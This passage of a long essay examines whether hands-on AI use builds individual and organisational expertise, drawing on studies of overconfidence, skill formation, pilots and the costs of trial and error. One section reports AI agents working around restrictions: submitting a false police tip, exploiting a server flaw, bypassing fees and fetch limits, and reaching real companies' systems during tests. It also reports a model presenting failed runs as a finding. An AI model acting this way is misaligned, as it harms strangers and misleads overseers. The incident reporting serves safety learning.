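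Participants who rated their own technical knowledge of AI more highly were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. Working through twenty problems didn't make people's estimates of the tool more accurate either. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants before and after the test how many problems ChatGPT would solve on its own. Among the 59 people who scored exactly 14, the average guess rose from 16.5 to 17.7, further from the truth. Participants received no marks during the test, so they had nothing to check the twenty plausible explanations they read against.

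The published version of this research covers two experiments with about 500 people, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the overestimates. But AI doesn't make people overconfident in every setting. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. They underestimated their scores by between half a question and one question on average, whether or not they had used AI, and the differences between groups were not significant. People may be more cautious when predicting a test score than when looking back on answers that a chatbot has just endorsed.

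Employers and schools cannot identify skilled AI users by asking people to rate their own skill. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of an AI literacy workshop, students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they used a model during a science task nor how well they did on it. The workshop changed how students used the model but hardly changed how they rated themselves.

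### Learning the work itself

People can't check a model's work without knowing the subject, and using AI may affect how well they learn it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, research done through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this effect on 52 programmers. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the entire solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

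The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute much of the gap to the group without AI running into more errors, a median of three compared with one. Some of those errors forced people to work out how Trio behaves.

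Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their work, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and dealt with errors themselves; they took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The highest score, 86%, came from two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions.

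The experiment lasted about an hour, and the researchers told people to work as fast as they could. It measured knowledge of Trio, not skill with AI. The participants also noticed the effect on their learning, as those with AI reported learning less than those without.

Other experiments found that AI improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. Students with AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and they kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial at the university in which researchers gave about 100 law students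 a series of connected legal tasks. Students who used AI early on did better later, even after losing access to it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, an interview with Daniel Schwarcz, who worked on the trial.

How people used AI helps reconcile the opposite average results. In both Shen and Tamkin's experiment and Contractor and Reyes's, people who used AI to understand the material learned more than people who used it to avoid the material. Access to AI allows both uses, but deadlines favour using it to avoid the material.

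### Access with and without training

If how people use AI matters so much, a short course might teach more than weeks of unguided use. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, a second could use a language model, and a third could use it after about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. Students with access alone did no better than those without AI, while students with training scored 0.27 grade points higher than those with access alone, about a third of a letter grade.

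*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two trials in an econometrics course at a Chilean university. Gallegos built a study assistant on ChatGPT from ten semesters of course materials and made it available to all students. Before the midterm exam, he sent a random third of them three messages encouraging them to use it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but grades did not improve. Before the final exam, he sent a random half of the students three messages on how to learn with it, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions. Their exam results rose by 0.21 standard deviations, and their chance of a passing grade rose by 12 percentage points. They did better on questions that required written reasoning, but not on multiple-choice questions.

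Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption, but his first trial is a weak test of adoption. Even if the assistant had raised each new user's grade by half a standard deviation, a large effect, an 11-percentage-point increase in use would have raised the group's average by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which a trial with 303 students could not have detected. The second result may be somewhat overstated, because the messages increased tutor-style use by only ten percentage points, a small change to produce such a gain across the whole group.

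Even allowing for that, both papers are evidence against the view that people have to discover everything by themselves. Neither compares training with long practice, since the students used AI for only one exam or one semester. People with a year's experience might not have needed a course. Training also has limits, and a lesson on how to use a tool doesn't necessarily cover when not to use it. METR taught its developers to use Cursor and gave them periodic feedback, but they still misjudged its effect on their work.

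### Which abilities grow with use

Premise 3 is most convincing for operating skill, which does exist and is different from general ability. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. Those with the model did better on average, but the gains were very uneven. People's ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and verify them predicted who gained, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Getting useful answers is well suited to practice, because a user can see at once that an answer is too long or misses the point, and can ask again. People probably improve at this by using AI, although the size of the effect is unknown and a short course may produce much of the same improvement.

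Judging whether a task suits AI is harder to learn. The classic demonstration is a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. Shen and Tamkin cite its main result, that consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average. But on one task, which the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model, consultants with AI did worse than those without it. The researchers called the boundary of the model's abilities a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The boundary has since moved, as current models can do much that GPT-4 could not.

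Easy access may also encourage people to use AI out of habit. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), an experiment on people's choices about when to use AI, participants said they would use it for 33% of tasks, while actual use was 47%. For easy tasks the figures were 20% and 38%, and there was no evidence that AI saved time or effort on them. Experienced developers seem to choose somewhat better. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data from METR's second trial and estimated that AI shortened tasks by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The data have the problems that METR described, but they suggest that developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if people like them had badly misjudged how much.

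Using AI therefore seems to give people a rough sense of which tasks it suits, mainly in work where they soon see the result. To refine that sense, they need to compare work done with AI to work done without it, which ordinary use doesn't involve. A hospital ward could do this with little extra work by having doctors write every tenth discharge letter without AI, timing both kinds, and asking a colleague to mark them without knowing which is which.

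Everyday use improves the ability to evaluate AI least, because people mostly turn to a model when they don't know the answer. They also rarely try to break it, so they learn little about how it fails under attack. Subject knowledge helps but isn't enough. In METR's first trial, three quarters of the developers read every line of code that the AI produced, and the developers as a group accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They could evidently tell good code from bad, but timing their work showed that they had misjudged the AI's overall effect on it. An institution that wants this ability needs access to a model, as well as staff and time set aside for testing.

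## Whether organisations learn from their experiments

A nurse who has worked out how to get accurate discharge letters from a chatbot takes that skill with her when she changes jobs. Premise 4 of the argument from hands-on use is that the hospital keeps some of it. In *Organizational Learning* (1988), a review of research, Barbara Levitt and James March wrote that an organisation learns when its people turn conclusions from past experience into routines that guide what others do, and that these routines outlast the people who devised them. By this standard, the hospital has learned something if a doctor who joins next year checks the medicines in each letter first because the ward's procedure requires it, even if nobody remembers which letter went wrong.

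### From private skill to shared practice

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on the related knowledge the firm already has. Companies therefore had a reason to do their own research even when they could read everyone else's, since it taught their scientists enough to understand other people's discoveries. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer recognises which new developments matter.

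This is good theoretical support for trying AI early. A council that has tested a model on its own files can judge which of another council's results would apply to it. But Cohen and Levinthal argued that an organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities, because it also depends on how well people communicate across departments and whether they know who knows what. Even if a hundred clerks each discover the same useful prompt, a new clerk won't benefit unless one of them shares it.

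Mollick's division of a company into Leadership, Lab and Crowd amounts to a plan for this communication. The Lab spreads employees' prompts. It also builds tests based on the company's own tasks, which individual employees have little reason to build themselves. Leadership can reward people for sharing. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that he has seen companies offer holidays, promotions and large cash rewards to employees who find important uses. His scheme comes from conversations with many organisations, but he does not compare companies that follow it with companies that don't.

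### Hidden use and false lessons

Rewards matter because employees have good reasons to keep quiet about using AI. According to Mollick, they may fear punishment under a vague policy, or expect to lose credit for work that colleagues admire. They may also suspect that a manager who learns how much AI does will cut jobs or demand more output. Mollick calls these employees "secret cyborgs". If they hide their methods, the organisation can't copy the good ones or correct the bad ones.

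Hidden use also makes AI's effects harder to measure. Suppose a council gives half its caseworkers a licensed assistant and compares them with the other half. If many in the other half are pasting files into private AI accounts, the comparison will understate how much AI helps, and the council may drop a useful tool.

A more common failure is to run a pilot without first recording how long the work takes. The organisation hands out licences, waits three months and asks staff how much time they saved. The programmers in METR's first trial knew their work unusually well, but they said AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

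Levitt and March describe a further problem, which they call superstitious learning. People feel strongly that experience has taught them something, but they are wrong about what caused the result. For example, a benefits office might introduce AI in January, when fewer claims always arrive. The seasonal drop shrinks the backlog, but the manager sincerely credits the AI and the office renews the licence. Organisations are prone to such mistakes because they run few experiments and change many things at once, and because the people who report on a project are often the ones who proposed it.

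Organisations can also become good at the wrong thing. Success with an inferior procedure can keep them from getting enough practice with a better one, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. For example, a department that has spent a year perfecting its prompts for weekly reports may be slow to consider whether the reports are still needed.

### Equal access, different results

Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning tested how organisations use equal access to AI in *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper about 515 high-growth start-ups in an online training programme. All the firms received technical training and credits for frontier models. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, a randomly selected group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their production, teams and business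 models around AI. The other firms attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, while their demand for labour did not change. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical start-up could expect.

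These firms overcame what Kim, Kim and Koning call the mapping problem, which is the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production. Their results support the first premise of the argument from hands-on use, since even the founders had not known where the value was. They cast some doubt on the second, because information about other firms made the difference. The comparison group had the same models and technical training but found fewer uses. For an organisation that already has a good model, well-chosen case studies may be more useful than access to a better model.

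The experiment does not show whether the firms kept what they learned. The researchers' registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), describes an eight-week programme, while the Harvard article says it was ten weeks. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog commentary written with the help of AI, points out that the data come from founders' weekly reports and that the paper does not measure the work's quality or errors. According to the commentary, one firm used an AI agent to draft plans for clinical trials without having a specialist check them. A mistake in those plans might be discovered only long after the programme ended. Founders can reorganise a small company in a week, but hospital managers would have to persuade departments, unions and probably a regulator.

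### More code than releases

Established companies have better records, at least in software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limits on use, so the paper treats the company's results as close to the best case.

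The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. A manager could not tell from this rise alone whether the target had worked or whether AI had doubled output. He and colleagues found little change at the time of the announcement. They compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change among co-workers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then grew with accumulated use to about 1.5 times the earlier level.

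The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. It may have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI. The researchers therefore place AI's effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times and say they cannot narrow the range with their data. They could estimate this range only because the company had logged each developer's AI use and kept records from well before the target. Nobody randomly assigned developers to use AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

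The averages also hid differences that would be useful to the company. Adoption raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the result was not statistically significant. The quarter of users who used AI most roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. He and colleagues caution that productive developers may simply use AI more.

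The company changed its routines, which counts as learning in Levitt and March's sense. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so automated systems took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. It is harder to say whether the company learned a good lesson. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. Programmers also pass knowledge to each other through code review, so reducing human review may have made it harder for individual skill to become shared practice.

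The evidence from public software projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review at 224 organisations with AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysts weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may explain it.

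More pull requests do not necessarily mean more software for customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched AI users with similar non-users and followed both over time, using activity records from the code-hosting site GitHub and data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. Commits (saved changes to the code) rose by 40% with tools that complete a line, by 140% once interactive agents were added, and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. MIT Sloan reports that these developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than non-users. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

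They attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity this low means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what that implies, suppose that output depends equally on coding, C, and on the remaining human work, H, such as deciding what to build and approving it. A standard production function with this elasticity is:

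output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Coding and the human work both start at 1. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and the human work stays the same, output rises by only about 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the result is close to the 30% the researchers observed.

An organisation's staff can therefore become much faster with AI while the organisation produces little more. Releases are an imperfect measure of output, since each may now contain more than before, but firm-level estimates of productivity gains are also modest. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, based on data from more than 12,000 European and American firms. That is far below the threefold increase in speed that technical workers reported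 to METR.

### Copilot trials in government

Two British evaluations show how much the design of a pilot determines what an organisation can learn from it. Both covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, in the last three months of 2024. The larger trial gave it to 20,000 civil servants. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Government Digital Service reported that users saved, by their own estimate, an average of 26 minutes a day, and that 82% would not want to return to working without it.

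The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 M365 Copilot licences. Its evaluators used surveys and watched staff carry out set tasks with and without Copilot. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot in the Department for Business and Trade* (2025) reported that Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, made slides faster but worse, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and worse. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, although they had collected little data on that question.

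The government learned from the larger trial that staff liked the tool. The smaller trial could support a rule for staff to follow, such as using Copilot for summaries but not for spreadsheets. However, its evaluators observed few people, and the rule about spreadsheets may already have been wrong by the time they published in August 2025, eight months after the pilot ended.

The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration's experience with GitHub Copilot shows why records from before a trial matter. In *Developer productivity with and without GitHub Copilot* (2026), Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues followed 25 of the agency's programmers who used the coding assistant and 14 who did not. The users were more active, but they had been more active before they got the assistant, and their activity did not change significantly afterwards. If the agency had compared the groups only afterwards, it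 would have credited the assistant with a difference that already existed. The sample was small and the assistant was much weaker than current tools, so the result is weak evidence about today's coding agents.

### What sixty clean cases can show

An organisation can learn less from even a careful pilot than its managers think. Suppose a council uses AI to summarise social workers' case files. An experienced colleague compares 60 summaries with the full files and finds no serious error, such as a missing allegation of violence. The council wants to conclude that the system is safe.

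If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask which value of p would make such a clean run happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". With 60 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/60, or 5%. The true rate may be much lower, but 60 cases are too few to show that with 95% confidence. If the council summarises 4,000 files a year, it cannot yet exclude 200 serious errors. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean cases, and even then 40 errors a year remain possible. A single error among the first 60 cases would raise the bound to nearly 8%, and the council would then need more than 470 cases in total, with no further errors, to reach 1%.

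These figures assume that the council picked the files at random and that the colleague catches every serious error. If she catches only half of them, the bound after 60 clean cases is about 10%. The second assumption is especially doubtful when the checker is busy, as the growth in approvals without comment at the software company suggests.

The council has to restart its count with each new version of the model. It may reasonably expect the new version to be at least as good, but the 60 clean cases came from the old one. At half an hour each, 300 checks take 150 hours. At twenty files a week, they take fifteen weeks, and the supplier may well replace the model before then.

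The council can reduce the work in later rounds of testing by keeping the test files and a list of the facts that each summary must contain. A colleague can then check a new version for omissions fairly quickly, although someone still has to look for invented statements. The council should also set aside some files that nobody uses while adjusting the instructions to the model. Otherwise the instructions may work well only on the files used to adjust them. Alternatively, the council could stay with one version for longer, if its supplier allows this or it runs the model itself, and accept that it will fall behind newer versions.

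The council has to record more than the number of errors if it is to learn anything from the pilot beyond the participants' impressions.

| What to record | Why the council needs it |
|---|---|
| Time taken and errors made on similar files without AI | Staff cannot reliably estimate the change from memory |
| Which files went to the AI, and who chose them | Caseworkers may send it the easy ones |
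| The model version, instructions and settings | The results apply only to that combination |
| Time spent checking and correcting | It may cancel the time saved on writing |
| Each error, its seriousness and how someone found it | A late discovery reveals a weakness in the checking too |
| Complaints and reopened cases in later months | Some errors come to light only then |
| Use of AI outside the pilot | Hidden use distorts the comparison |

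The council should also decide in advance which result would make it stop. Without such a rule, managers who like the project can find a reason to continue after almost any outcome. Files in which a mistake could injure somebody need a stricter limit, and people outside the council have an interest in where it is set.

### How long the lessons last

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has built a measure of the kind that Mollick recommends. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work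 on every task if an employee had submitted it, so the score does not mean that the models could take over 65% of the work.

One failure resembles superstitious learning. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A reader with little knowledge of the subject might have believed it.

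The test also led Epoch to partly automate basic chart-making. Its staff removed that task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. This is an example of premise 4, since the staff tried the model on a known task, compared the result with a fixed standard and changed their routine.

In November Epoch tested six models again, including newer versions of the two leaders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of public benchmarks. An organisation choosing by public scores would have thought them interchangeable. But the set of tasks is small, so a few tasks could account for much of the gap. Epoch's staff also evaluate AI for a living, so a council would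 need a good deal of help to write a comparable test.

Between the two rounds, about a month apart, the best score rose from 65% to 82%, if the rounds are comparable. The kind of mistake also changes. Mollick writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. Staff trained in 2024 to look for made-up references may now find that all the references are genuine and miss a poor judgement in the conclusion.

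Other lessons remain useful after a model is replaced. At the software company, developers' gains kept growing with accumulated use across three major model releases, while AI users gained no measurable extra advantage over non-users after any of the releases. Few non-users remained by then, so the estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with working habits carrying over from one model to the next. An error rate applies only to the model version tested, but test files, a marking standard and a record of how long the work takes without AI stay useful for years. An organisation can start collecting them with whatever model it already has.

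This slow accumulation fits the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in AI's capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as a reason to reform institutions, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs. Their essay sets out a worldview and a research programme, so it is not independent evidence, but the gap that Demirer and colleagues found between code and releases is what one would expect if they are right.

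The claim that organisations need to reorganise around AI could turn out to be wrong if models become good enough to do whole jobs, including the checking, with little reorganisation. Epoch handed over the making of its charts to AI without redesigning the organisation, but so far that is one basic task. Tasks that call for judgement still need a person to find and fix the mistakes.

Slow organisational change is a reason to start using AI models early, because absorptive capacity takes time to build and a late starter may not know what to look for. But it also weakens the case for giving every organisation the newest model at once. A council that has not yet measured the error rate of last spring's model would learn little more by getting this month's model a few weeks sooner.

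## Who bears the cost of learning by trial

Premise 5 of the argument from hands-on use is that the expertise people gain is worth more than the mistakes they make while learning. Whether that is true depends a good deal on who suffers from the mistakes. A design studio that pays for a useless AI subscription loses some money and learns something. If a hospital's discharge letter leaves out a blood thinner, the hospital may also learn something, but the patient may have a stroke.

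### Own losses and other people's

An organisation that experiments with AI can waste money, leak its trade secrets or let its staff fall out of practice. Premise 5 is convincing for losses like these because the people who decide to experiment also bear them, receive the benefits, and can stop when experimenting no longer seems worthwhile. They may misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's programmers did, but a government has no obvious reason to think it would judge better.

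Organisations left to themselves may run too few experiments with AI models. Arrow pointed out in his 1962 paper that firms invest too little in learning because their experience also benefits other firms, which don't pay for it. For example, a studio that publishes what went wrong in its trial saves the next studio from paying for the same subscription.

Harm to outsiders works in the opposite direction. Let B be the value of a trial to the organisation that runs it, C its own costs, S the benefit to others who learn from the results, and H the harm to others. The organisation gains if B > C, but society as a whole gains only if:

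B + S > C + H

Suppose a benefits office expects £50,000 of value from a trial that costs it £20,000, while the AI's errors cost claimants £40,000 in missed payments. The office gains £30,000, but the office and its claimants together lose £10,000. If ten other offices each gain £5,000 from reading the results, the trial has an overall net gain of £40,000. The claimants still lose £40,000 without having been asked. Premise 5 is incomplete for this second kind of cost because a net gain doesn't settle whether the office may impose the loss or who should compensate the claimants.

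Organisations also learn less from mistakes that hurt other people, because they may never hear about them or may not believe what they hear. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should examine. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The model was only one cause. But this went on for years while parents complained, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

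Many mistakes harm both the people who make them and others. A hospital that leaks data usually leaks its patients' data. Lawyers who rely on a chatbot's false citations embarrass themselves and waste the court's time. In a mild case reported by Fortune (2025), Anthropic's lawyers admitted that Claude had supplied a false author and title for a citation in an expert's report. The link and page numbers were correct, so a reader could still find the article. Clients can suffer greater harm. An entry in the AI Incident Database, dated May 2026, alleges that a law firm's use of AI harmed litigants.

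### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

AI agents, which act on websites as well as writing text, make it easier to harm strangers by accident. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form on a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

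Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases from its tests and internal use. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach restricted data, and used URL-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which draws on press reports, adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form and that the department processed none of them.

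Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact, and the known harm does seem small. The police system marked the tip as spam and no detective saw it, but Anthropic had not built that filter. If the tip had got through, officers might have spent time on a witness who did not exist, and a grieving family might have heard about a new lead. Novaknown reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the department on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

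Anthropic learned that its models tend towards what it calls "persistence", working around a restriction when they can't complete a task as given. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company is changing its training in response. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

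Anthropic could probably have learned most of this from a contained test, by copying a few thousand web pages onto an isolated network and sending every completed form to a dummy server. Haiku would presumably have invented the same witness there. But a copy can't reproduce everything. In a related test, Claude was supposed to fill out forms and stop before the final step, but several times it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. An engineer who built a copy of the site from the outside might also have assumed that page existed.

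Containment can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking ability in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was instructed that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one case it reached several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Anthropic found three of the incidents in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in a set that the search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million.

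These models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would break into a system, but they do suggest some simple precautions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope might have prevented all the July incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check the company has since built, which blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

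Anthropic could at least review its records. A travel agency whose AI agent submits a customer's visa form too early may keep no transcript, and may discover the mistake only when the customer is refused at the border.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking the exchange's AI tools. According to the company's account in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool in June and downloaded malicious software instead. Binance detected it and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. At the second interview they gave the engineer an assignment, and downloading it gave them control of the engineer's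 computer.

By 20 October the intruders were moving to two more computers. Binance's internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). They then used stolen credentials and an internal service that authorises transfers to send out almost $400 million. They followed this with $1.4 billion in bitcoin and dozens of further transactions.

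Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion, which left the thieves with roughly $3.5 billion. The exchange says it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, so it seems to have spared its customers most of the loss, although it temporarily suspended withdrawals. The theft may later harm other people too. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it, and investigators from the United Nations and several countries say the North Korean government spends much of the cryptocurrency it steals on ballistic missiles.

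The company has since rebuilt the affected systems, tightened its controls on devices and wallets, and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. It also discovered that it had no quick way to revoke access, and had to work out procedures while the money was leaving. A drill with test wallets would have shown this at almost no cost. Binance could also have given its security staff control of one engineer's computer and asked them to see how far they could get with the AI tools. They might not have found the thieves' exact route, but they would probably have noticed that the tools offered a way towards the wallets.

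The theft is only modest evidence about the harm from learning to use AI, because Binance was not running a trial and most of the attack would have worked in a company without AI. The security executive Ori Segal made this point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), arguing that the exchange's AI tool was the only new element. The June episode may be a more useful warning for organisations that encourage experiments, because attackers can exploit staff who download any tool that looks promising. A list of approved tools and safe places to get them removes much of that risk and hardly slows learning.

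### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 deliberately exposes patients to an AI's mistakes in stages. The AI, from the company Nolla Health, may issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For later patients, up to the 500th, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

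To see how this moves the risk, suppose that the AI chooses an unsuitable treatment for 2% of patients and that physicians recognise nine out of ten such choices. Later, the AI treats 200 patients a week and a physician checks 20 of them. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Patients | Physician's check | Unsuitable prescriptions | Reach a patient | Found afterwards |
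|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Before the prescription takes effect | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Next 400 | After the decision | 8 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Each later 200 | Weekly sample of 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.36 |

In the first stage, the physician protects patients. In the second, patients suffer the effects of mistakes, and the physician makes sure that somebody learns from those mistakes. In the third, checking the sample would find an unsuitable prescription about once every three weeks. That is often enough to notice if the system gets much worse, but it does little to help most of the patients affected.

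This is defensible for acne creams, because a poor choice usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, though doctors advise against some of them in pregnancy. It would be much harder to defend for blood thinners. The number of patients also limits what the state can learn before it loosens the checks. By the rule of three, if 100 patients are treated without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. A patient count is therefore a weak test by itself, and the state also needs to decide which error rate would send the pilot back a stage.

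The pilot works like a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes certain rules for named participants, for a limited time or number of customers, and supervises them closely in return. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an early one for financial firms in 2016. The American AI Action Plan would have sandbox participants share their data and results, which increases S in the inequality above. The European Union's AI Act also addresses H by keeping participants liable for damage their experiments cause to third parties, though it spares them administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. A company that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to design a safer trial, but liability does little for a claimant who never learns that an AI misread the file.

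### Drug trials, student pilots and chemistry sets

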